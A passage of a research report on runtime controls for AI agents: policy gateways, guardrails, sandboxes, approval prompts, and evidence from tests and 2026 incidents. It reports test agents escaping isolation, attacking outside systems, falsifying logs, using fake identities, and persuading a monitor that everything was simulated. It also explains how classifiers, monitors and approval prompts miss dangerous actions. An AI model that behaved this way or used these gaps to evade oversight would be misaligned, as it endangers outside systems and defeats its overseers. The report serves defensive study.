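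A rule can also differ from what the business wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a nearly identical rule and describes the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule refuses a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, and changing `<` to `<=` fixes it. Finding this kind of mistake requires comparing the rule with the refund policy, because the rule itself is consistent.

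Some limits are awkward to write in Cedar. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Cedar has no floating-point numbers, so a rule about $450.50 needs a special decimal type. Cedar also has no regular expressions, the usual way to describe patterns in text. Its simple wildcard can match email addresses ending in a company's domain but can't recognise a valid bank account number.

### When several rules apply

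In Cedar, a matching `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

This design is safe, but it can produce unexpected results. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold-tier customers, and a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule overrides the first, so gold customers get no refunds.

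AWS translates rules into mathematical formulas to find such conflicts before the rules take effect. The same analysis also detects rules that can never apply, such as one requiring a customer to be both gold and platinum, and rules that allow everything. If it finds an error when someone attaches the rules to a gateway, the attachment fails with an explanation.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a set of rules, which may be its most practical use. In one of AWS's examples, a rule gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. As a result, an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. A reviewer could easily miss this because the added condition seems to make the rule stricter, but the software reports that the new version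 is more permissive.

Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model draft it in Cedar. AWS then checks that the draft refers to real tools and inputs, and runs the mathematical analysis. These checks make a drafted rule much safer to use, but they would not have caught the difference between "$500 or less" and "less than $500".

Exact rules do not suit every risk. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes adding custom code that runs before or after each tool call. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows another method, in which a screening service scores content from 0 to 1 and a Cedar rule blocks the request if the score crosses a threshold. Kaptein and colleagues suggested much the same arrangement.

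### Rules with a memory

In August 2026 AWS added *temporal policies*, which take into account the agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives examples of behavior that rules miss when they check each call separately. An agent might look up one customer's account and then transfer money to a different account, or place a series of orders just under the approval threshold.

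The rules are written in Dogwood, an open-source language built on Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, existing Cedar rules still work in Dogwood, which also denies any action that no rule allows. One sample rule from AWS permits a transfer only if a balance lookup within the past hour returned the destination account number. This blocks payments to accounts the agent has never looked up, but it might not stop the agent from looking up an attacker's account and then paying it, so the lookup tool needs its own limits.

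A temporal policy could stop the third refund in the earlier example by adding up what the agent has paid in the session. That total depends on how the customer's software defines a session. The AWS gateway does not create session IDs, so AWS requires the software to generate one and include it with every request. If the software generated a new ID for each refund, the total would start from zero every time. Leaving the ID out is safer, because the request then fails.

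AWS released *rate limits* for the gateway at the same time. These cap how many requests a user's agents make, how many tokens (units of text) the models process for that user, and how long connections stay open. The limits apply per second or per minute. They would quickly slow an agent that keeps retrying a failing tool, but an agent that issues one wrong refund an hour would never reach them.

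### Can mathematics prove that an agent will follow the rules?

AWS released Greenlight as a preview on 1 December 2026. It helps companies write rules and searches for weaknesses in them before they take effect. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

1. A team chooses material such as security standards, procedures and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
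2. Greenlight uses mathematical logic to find rules that conflict and routes by which the agent could reach something it should not.
3. The team looks at which recorded calls the new rules would have blocked, then approves or changes them.
4. Greenlight sends the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, which enforces them outside the agent.
5. The team can later supply records of the agent's activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for approval.

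Greenlight blocks tools and network destinations that the team has not approved. This could close part of the gap around the gateway, since a sandboxed agent with no route to the ordering system cannot reach it directly.

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that automated reasoning can prove or disprove a claim with "100% certainty", and reports the company's view that customers therefore need to test each rule only once. "100% certainty" is a fair description of mathematical proof, but the conclusion about testing goes too far, because a proof covers a model of the system and the real system may differ from it.

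CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports several limits of Greenlight described by the analyst Frank Dickson of Dickson Research. The analysis depends on tools correctly reporting what they did, so the proof does not account for an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a name does not cover another spelling. The permission check examines the gateways a customer specifies and does not confirm that the agent cannot reach a different one. Dickson still considers Greenlight a real advance, because it checks every order in which an agent could call its tools rather than the few a tester thought to try.

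Some instructions cannot be translated into enforceable rules at all. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda of Info-Tech, points out that a finance department can set a refund cap, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

Greenlight's users are mostly at the planning stage. Pogorelec reports that Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that agents follow airline policies, and that LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants an audit trail showing why its agents made each decision. AWS plans to add support for groups of agents.

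AWS announced other controls at the same conference. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) lists previews of separate identities for agents and of dollar limits on AI model spending. Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* that the launches mixed finished services with previews and commitments for 2027. A company choosing controls for an agent it already runs should rely on the finished services.

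### Microsoft

Microsoft spreads its controls over several products. The one closest to a tool call is Guardrails, in Foundry, its platform for building agents. Microsoft's 18 November 2026 blog post *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* describes a guardrail as a set of controls, each of which defines a risk, the point at which to check for it and the response. The table applies the four possible points to Microsoft's example, in which someone tells a human resources agent to ignore company policy and retrieve a colleague's salary.

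| Where the guardrail checks | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| User input | The instruction to ignore company policy |
| Tool call | The agent's request for the colleague's record |
| Tool response | The salary in the record that comes back |
| Output | The salary in the agent's answer |

All four checks can help with a request to read data, such as a salary, because the data does no harm until it reaches the person asking. Only the first two can stop a purchase or payment, because the tool has already made it by the time it responds.

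Microsoft Foundry's guardrails start from a list of risks, while AWS's Cedar rules start from a list of permitted actions. Foundry's approach is better at catching hidden instructions, which nobody can describe in advance. It is less suited to enforcing a €5,000 spending limit, where a company wants the same result every time, so a company building a procurement agent on Foundry would probably want a second control for the limit.

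An administrator has to create a guardrail, choose its controls and assign it to an agent or model that supports it. Microsoft recommends testing it with both ordinary and hostile prompts. The ordinary prompts are useful because a guardrail that blocks every attack may also block a lot of legitimate work.

Foundry can also limit what an agent reads. Its shared knowledge service, Foundry IQ, can check a user's permissions at search time and respect the sensitivity labels on documents. An agent that answers questions about parental leave would then find the leave policy but not another employee's confidential file. This protection depends on the files having the right permissions, and many companies have documents that too many people can open.

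The Agent Governance Toolkit is a separate open-source project that Microsoft released in April 2026. Dickson describes both it and AgentCore Policy as gatekeepers that enforce rules outside the agent. The toolkit suits companies whose agents run on several clouds, but a developer has to add it to each agent, so it can't govern an agent that another department built without it.

Two other Microsoft products cover agents' identities and who is responsible for them. Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity in the company directory, the system that manages employees' accounts, so an administrator can suspend an agent without suspending any other account. Agent 365 lets administrators list the company's agents and review their activity. Both products can help contain a misbehaving agent, but neither checks whether an €18,000 purchase order is within the limit.

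Microsoft has also published a plan for combining these parts. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes the plan's nine areas of governance and four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. The plan could help a company find gaps in its own governance, but the company still has to configure each product separately.

### Google Cloud

Google's equivalent of the AgentCore gateway is Agent Gateway, part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. It manages agents' connections to tools, models and other agents. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a tutorial for developers, combines two kinds of check. The first uses the agent's identity to determine what the agent may connect to. The second uses a service called Model Armor to screen the content that passes through.

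The two checks complement each other. An identity rule can stop the procurement agent from connecting to the payroll system, even if the request looks harmless. Content screening can catch a hidden instruction in a quote from a supplier the agent is allowed to contact.

Model Armor has a choice of modes much like AWS's. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* explains that a company can have it block and redact content that breaks the rules, or only inspect the content and log violations. A company that says it uses Model Armor on its agents may therefore be logging violations without blocking them.

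Administrators must set up screening themselves. Google Cloud instructs them to switch on the Model Armor service, create at least one template of rules in the same region as the gateway, and connect the template to the gateway. Model Armor doesn't support some kinds of content, so administrators should check that the list of supported types includes everything their company's agents send.

Google has been extending the screening beyond the gateway. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*, which covers announcements from its 2026 Next conference, lists protection for agents running on Google's own platform and for Google Cloud's MCP servers. Support for LangChain was in preview. These integrations require no changes to an agent's code, which makes it more realistic to cover existing agents.

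As with AWS, an agent that reaches a tool by another route bypasses the gateway. Google's tutorial describes an optional private setup that takes the tool servers off the public internet. It takes more work, but a company with sensitive tools should probably choose it.

### Business software: registers and refusals

Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday sell software that holds customer records, IT requests and employee data. They are well placed to control agents because many harmful actions take place in one of their databases. For example, a payroll system can block a change to an employee's bank details no matter what software requests it.

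Cloud and business software platforms offer products for managing agents that do two different jobs. Workday's Agent System of Record and ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, both announced in 2025, give a company a central place to list and manage its agents. Salesforce has a similar dashboard for Agentforce, its agent platform. A company can use such a register to find agents that nobody owns, or cases where two departments have built the same one. On the five-level scale, the register counts as recording and, when someone has set up alerts, also as detecting.

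A register can also stop an agent if the register is connected to the agent's credentials. The simplest test is to suspend an agent in the register and see whether its next tool call fails. If the call succeeds, the suspension changed only the agent's status in the register, and the agent can still act.

On cloud and business software platforms, the controls that block an agent's actions mostly come from the permissions already applied to people. A Salesforce agent works under a user account, so Salesforce can refuse to show it a record that the account is not allowed to open. These record permissions apply only within Salesforce, so they cannot stop an agent that has read a customer's record from pasting the contents into another company's software.

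*Static AI Policy Is No Longer Enough*, an essay by Scott published by Workday, describes a fuller set of controls. Some set an agent's boundaries before launch. Others work during a task, checking permissions and blocking risky actions or sending them to a manager. The company then monitors for agents that have drifted from what it approved. Scott notes that a payroll assistant that answers questions is much less risky than one that can change bank details. He says a company should retest an agent whenever its instructions, model, data or tools change.

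The essay makes a sensible but general argument from a vendor's perspective, and does not specify how to write a rule or what happens when a check fails. Its most concrete example comes from a customer, McKee Foods, which gives each agent its own digital identity and credentials.

ServiceNow and Salesforce may get some of their future controls from AWS. Pogorelec reports that both are building Greenlight into their products and services, or plan to. Customers could then apply one set of rules across several systems, but they would also depend more on AWS. CBINEWS reports that AWS has not published terms for moving rules to another vendor.

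### Coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents that write and run software, often on a developer's own computer. Most of their work never passes through a company's gateway, so the controls that come with the product matter more.

Both products can ask the developer for approval before running a command or changing a file. Developers can relax these prompts, and many have good reason to, because a long task may otherwise stop dozens of times. Consent fatigue is a problem here too.

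A sandbox restricts an agent without anyone having to watch it. The operating system limits which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach. If downloaded code contains a hidden instruction to send the developer's passwords to a stranger, the agent may obey, but the operating system blocks the connection.

In its account of the Codex agent loop, OpenAI says that the sandbox applies to Codex's own tool for running commands, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A developer who connects Codex to a production database through MCP therefore depends on the database's permissions to limit what the agent can do there.

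Both products also let administrators impose settings that individual developers cannot override, such as a ban on the mode that skips approval. This is the most important setting for a large organisation, because otherwise each developer decides how much protection the company has.

Anthropic's Claude apps gateway is another central control. According to AWS, it identifies the developer, applies the policy for the developer's group, checks a spending cap and passes the request to the model. The gateway controls access to the model rather than the tools, so it can refuse a developer who has used up a budget. But if the model replies with a command to delete a folder, that command runs on the developer's machine, where only the local prompts and sandbox can stop it.

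Developers can add Greenlight to Claude Code and Codex as a plugin and ask it to suggest rules for an agent they are building. The AgentCore gateway or Strands Box enforces those rules, so a developer who installs the plugin without either of them gets suggestions but no enforcement.

### How many agents can a product see, and how many can it stop?

Most large companies will use several of these products at once. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent*, published by a technology research firm on 9 November 2026, compares 23 products and lists 46 in total. The list includes products from AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Salesforce, ServiceNow, security companies and makers of compliance software.

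Frontier argues that "AI governance" has become a confusing label because it covers at least four jobs: running a company's overall AI programme, checking how particular models and applications behave, authorising decisions in live systems, and detecting attacks. A product may do one of these jobs well but offer little for the others.

The comparison's most useful idea is the distinction between *reach*, which is how much of a company's AI a product can find and list, and *enforceable authority*, which is how much of it the product can constrain. Suppose a company's register lists all 200 of its agents, but only 60 send their tool calls through a gateway that enforces rules. The register's reach is 200, and the gateway's authority covers 60. A manager who sees only the register might believe that the company controls all 200.

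Conversely, a gateway can reliably block a tool call but lack any information about the business duty behind the rule, such as a contract that forbids sharing a certain client's data. Frontier concludes that companies need both kinds of product.

Frontier also advises buyers to work out how controls will fit together before buying a central console, because products that appear on the same screen may not share rules or be able to enforce them. It also advises them to consider whether controls would make every legitimate action slow or expensive, because the agents may then no longer be worth running.

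The comparison rests on public documents available on 9 November 2026. Frontier separates documented controls from vendors' claims, launches and previews, and treats a lack of public evidence as an open question rather than proof that a feature is missing. The method is careful, but it favours companies that publish a lot of documents and cannot show whether a documented gate would survive an attack. Frontier does not rank or certify the products. Its assessment predates Greenlight by three weeks.

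The final table places the main products on the five levels. Each product's level is the strongest a customer can get by configuring it properly, so a careless set-up may achieve much less.

| Product | What it can do | Release status and date |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Policy | Gate in ENFORCE mode, record in LOG_ONLY mode | Available, March 2026 |
| AWS temporal policies and rate limits | Gate | Announced August 2026 |
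| AWS Greenlight | Gate, through AgentCore or Strands Box | Preview, December 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry Guardrails | Detect and gate | Described by Microsoft, November 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | Gate | Open-source release, April 2026 |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Gate access and contain | Preview announced May 2025 |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Record, detect and help to contain | Announced November 2025 |
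| Google Agent Gateway with Model Armor | Gate when blocking, record when only inspecting | Announced 2026, with LangChain support in preview |
| Salesforce Agentforce permissions | Gate inside Salesforce | Available, October 2024 |
| ServiceNow AI Control Tower | Record and detect | Announced May 2025 |
| Workday Agent System of Record | Record and detect | Announced February 2025 |
| Anthropic Claude Code prompts and sandbox | Gate | Product available, May 2025 |
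| OpenAI Codex prompts and sandbox | Gate | Product available, October 2025 |

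## Do runtime controls hold up in tests and in incidents?

In published tests, gates stop most forbidden actions when someone has written rules for the risks being tested. Less evidence comes from everyday use, and much of that is from companies that sell the products. In the most serious incidents of 2026, the organisations testing agents had switched off some gates, and the rest were misconfigured or too weak.

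### AgentSpec: good results on known risks

Wang and colleagues tested their rule language, AgentSpec, on three kinds of agent. They wrote one set of rules by hand and had OpenAI's o1 model write another.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 instructions in 25 categories | Flagged over 90% of risky programs | Caught 87% |
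| Robot | 250 instructions that could cause harm such as fire or breakage | The robot completed no hazardous task | Missed about 29% of unsafe tasks |
| Self-driving car | 8 traffic situations | The car passed all 8 | The car passed 5 |

A company should expect worse results than those in the third column, because Wang and colleagues based the hand-written rules for code and robots on the risk descriptions in the test sets and took the driving rules from an earlier project on the same situations. The results show that AgentSpec can express rules against known risks, but not that those rules will catch new ones.

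The figure for code also depends on people, because the rules paused a suspicious program until someone had inspected it, and the researchers did the inspecting. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share flagged rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alert in six was a false alarm, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. False alarms would probably make up a much larger share of alerts in ordinary work, where most programs are harmless.

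With AgentSpec's rules, the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a drop of about one-thirteenth. The delay was negligible, not counting any time spent waiting for a person. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the code agent's runs took about 25 seconds.

Some of o1's rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against harmful pouring that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. A company that has a model draft its rules should therefore test them on permitted actions as well as forbidden ones. The robot figures are hard to reconcile because the paper gives 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky tasks they stopped.

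### Designs with less evidence

There is little or no evidence that some of the most detailed designs, including the path rules of Kaptein and colleagues, prevent violations. In preliminary tests by Joshi and colleagues, a prototype took less than 10 milliseconds per decision on a single machine, which is fast enough to be practical, but they did not measure how many violations it stops.

Newer models create a different problem for testers because they may not attempt any action that a gate should stop. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) examined how agents recover from interrupted operations, when a careless agent might repeat an action or take an unauthorised one. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, completed all 288 test episodes without proposing an unauthorised action, so the gate denied nothing and the researchers could not measure how well it worked.

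This is good news about the model, but 288 episodes without a failure are too few to rule out rare ones. If the episodes were independent and typical of real work, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten failures a day for a company running 1,000 such tasks daily. In AgentSpec's test, the code agent likewise refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so there were no deletions for the rule to block.

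A gate also works only if its settings can express the rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. Those controls could cover an estimated 16.6% of the rules, based on an automated classifier, and labels from human annotators supported a lower figure. A permission setting can block a command or a file path, but it can't check the contents of a file, as "never commit secrets" would require. For most of these rules, a developer has to rely on the model to follow the instruction or add another control.

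### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent now checks actions automatically by default. In *auto mode*, a classifier checks each proposed action that no rule already allows. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some configurations, including one for US health data rules, still start in manual mode.

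Anthropic reports that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions (false positives) and lets through 17% of dangerous ones (false negatives). *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. For example, a developer might ask an agent to "clean up the old test servers" without saying which servers count as old, and the classifier has to judge how much the developer has authorised. Error rates on such prompts are not directly comparable with rates on everyday work, but these are the cases where a company most needs auto mode to be right.

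Anthropic has acknowledged a weakness of this kind. According to WorkOS's account, the classifier looks for evidence of approval but does not always check whether the approval covers everything the action would affect. Permission to delete one server might therefore pass as permission to delete ten. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement on running the agent without permission checks, but calls it "arguably a regression" from careful manual review of high-stakes infrastructure.

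### Do people read approval prompts?

Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic. A careful reviewer would also approve most requests, because most are harmless. If 99% of an agent's requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The approval rate therefore doesn't support WorkOS's conclusion that prompts approved this often don't really work as a control.

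A better test includes a request that the reviewer should refuse. The programmer Simon Willison describes one that Anthropic published, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal permission prompts. According to a blog post by Hyrax, people caught 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic benefits from this result because it supports the switch to auto mode, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own systems. Even so, a company should not assume that a person will catch a dangerous command just because a prompt appears.

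Direct evidence on consent fatigue is weaker, because a test with one dangerous prompt per session cannot show how fast attention declines as prompts multiply. Even an attentive reviewer may step in too late. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent may already have broken a rule before it asks for approval, and that an attacker could lead it to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions.

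Auto mode reduces the number of prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Adobe, a person reviews the finished code change rather than the hundreds of commands that produced it. Reviewing the finished work suits software development because a reviewer can reject a bad change before release. It works less well for commands with immediate effects, such as sending a file to an outsider, because the review comes too late to stop them.

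### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. In a hypothetical company, agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 5 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise about 200 false alarms a day and about 5 correct ones.

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | All calls |
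|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 4.75 | 199.9 | 204.65 |
| Not flagged | 0.25 | 9,795.1 | 9,795.35 |

The detector raises about 205 alerts a day, and fewer than 5 of them are real, or one in every 43. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours. If the reviewer recognised only 13.6% of the harmful calls, as in Anthropic's test, they would catch fewer than one a day on average.

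Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few harmful calls. With the error rates Anthropic gives for auto mode, the same calls would produce about 44 alerts, about 4 of them real. The detector would miss slightly more of the harmful calls, but a reviewer could examine each alert properly.

The company could also have the software block every flagged call. This would stop nearly all the harmful ones without waiting for a person, but it would also block about 200 legitimate calls a day. Long tasks would be the most likely to be interrupted. If each harmless call has an independent 2% chance of being blocked, a task with 50 calls has only a 36% chance of finishing without a wrongful block. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, that chance rises to 82%. A sensible compromise is to block flagged calls only when their effects would be hard to reverse.

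### The 2026 incidents

In three sets of incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests acted against real outside systems. The testers had disabled safeguards that normally accompany the released models so they could measure the models' capabilities. The table compares the remaining controls on the five levels.

| Level | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases | UK AI Security Institute |
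|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Insufficient: agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task | Absent: instructions did not define which systems were in scope | Absent: no specific instruction against deceiving outsiders |
| Record | Mostly worked, with some falsified entries | Worked well enough for a later search | Worked |
| Detect | Insufficient: early alerts did not end the tests | Insufficient: Anthropic found the cases afterwards | Insufficient: the alert came about three days after the first action |
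| Gate | Network isolation insufficient, production checks absent | Network isolation misconfigured, production checks absent | Internet access deliberately open, production checks absent |
| Contain | Late | Absent during the runs | Worked within about an hour of the alert |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This outside account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research.

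The agents had no direct internet access, but OpenAI found that this was not enough, because they could reach shared internal services that provided an indirect route. The company's monitoring did raise alerts:

1. On 27 June, an alert led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
2. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down, withdrew the agents' credentials and fixed the known weaknesses.
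3. On 7 July, cybersecurity testing resumed.
4. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different weakness. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
5. On 19 July, a further alert led to an investigation. OpenAI then stopped the active tests and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July.

The first alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the main weakness in detection was the response to alerts. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software to end a test if nobody responds, which is the only one of these measures that would contain an agent without a person's help. This approach depends on keeping false alarms down, since reviewing 200 alerts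 a day for 30 minutes each would take 100 hours of staff time.

OpenAI believes its production controls would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, using the production version of Codex and its instructions reduced the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks tool calls requiring extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. Both results are promising, and the first suggests that written instructions can be very effective even though they enforce nothing. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself after the incident, and METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

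The incident also showed that a company needs logs its agents cannot alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

METR's evidence has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

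#### Anthropic's four cases

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The four cases covered seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

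Misconfigured isolation was the immediate cause of the incidents, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened without it. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

Anthropic later tested whether auto mode would have stopped the models in the first three cases. The classifier would have denied these shares of their actions:

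- Claude Mythos 5: 66%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 55%
- An internal research model: 7%

The 7% may be low because Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block intended cybersecurity exercises, and this run looked unusually like one. None of these figures measures the share of harm that auto mode would have prevented, because an attack's success can depend on whether a single essential step is blocked and on how the model reacts. In limited experiments, Opus 4.7 generally abandoned the attack after a block, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic did not test enough to establish how often Mythos 5 would eventually get through.

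A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, did worse on the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Monitors should still read the reasoning, because it can reveal bad intentions, but a company also needs controls that the agent's explanations cannot influence, such as a list of permitted network destinations.

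#### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately opened the internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own cases. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed the connection to download tools, and that staff had not expected them to use it against real people.

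AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

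The maintainer refused, so human approval worked as a gate, though the intended victim controlled it, not AISI. The sandbox around AISI's other systems also held. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases.

The first unsanctioned actions took place on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It is now tightening limits on network access and adding live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions.

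### What does this mean for ordinary businesses?

The incident rates do not apply to office work. Agents went out of scope in 8% of AISI's runs, but the agents had been told to break into computers, normal safeguards were off, and some tasks were extremely difficult or impossible. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

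Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own experiments give some reason for caution. It gave agents simulated tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates are probably higher than a business would see, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour. But business agents also get impossible tasks, for example when a supplier's website is down or a permission is missing, so a company should make it easy for an agent to stop and report that it cannot finish.

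The failures in the systems and procedures around the agents are more likely to recur in business. Any company can leave a network connection open by mistake, overlook a shared service, or receive an alert that nobody has clear authority to act on. AI developers with large security teams made such mistakes, so smaller companies probably will too. But companies can normally keep the safeguards that the testers switched off.

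The number of known incidents is not a reliable measure of how often agents misbehave. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case because it overlooked a set of runs. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to record such events systematically. A business that keeps few logs and rarely searches them could know of no incidents even if its agents had misbehaved.

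Tests of enforcement systems have the opposite weakness, because researchers know in advance what they are looking for. Researchers also often test agents under unrealistic conditions. According to a blog post about Davidovich, Amar, Rozencwajg and Hiltch's *Permission Denied* (2026), coding benchmarks typically give agents full administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. *Permission Denied* instead tests agents under an enforced security policy, which is closer to how a large company would run them. An agent's score on an ordinary benchmark may therefore overstate how much work it can finish under a company's controls.

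Results also become outdated quickly. *Permission Denied* ran most of its Claude models with version 2.1.206 of Claude Code but needed a later version for the newly released Claude Opus 5, which 2.1.206 could not run. By November, *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* was using version 2.1.330.

A company can get more relevant evidence by repeatedly testing its own set-up with forbidden actions, such as sending unapproved laptop orders to a copy of its ordering system. If the software blocked all 59 of 59 randomly chosen attempts, the company could be 95% confident that the software would block at least 95% of similar attempts.

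## How many deployed agents run under such controls, and who checks?

A company that tests its own controls rarely has to publish the results, so outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to disclose. The AI Agent Index, a public database built by academic researchers, collects those disclosures. In the 2025 edition, 20 of 30 prominent agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results. These figures cover products, so they don't measure how many companies have switched the controls on.

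### What does the AI Agent Index cover?

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, used language models to search for candidates and found 95. To be included, an agent had to meet three sets of conditions at the end of 2025:

- **Agency.** The agent could do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without help, change things in other systems and handle vague instructions.
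- **Impact.** The agent attracted a lot of public interest, or its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a recognised group of leading AI companies.
- **Practicality.** The public could use the agent for general tasks without software engineering skills.

Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The conditions exclude agents that companies build for their own use, such as an in-house procurement agent. The Index also counts each product once, however many companies use it.

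The researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, mostly from public documents, websites and demonstrations. The table gives the results most relevant to runtime control.

| Subject | What developers documented | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 4 agents have their own system card | 25 have no published internal safety results |
| Outside testing | 3 agents | No information for 23 |
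| Sandboxing | 9 agents | 9 have no documented guardrails of any kind |
| Monitoring | 10 agents show detailed records of their actions | 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
| Stopping | 20 agents | 4 act autonomously with no documented way to stop them |

The rows do not add up to 30 because some agents fit neither description.

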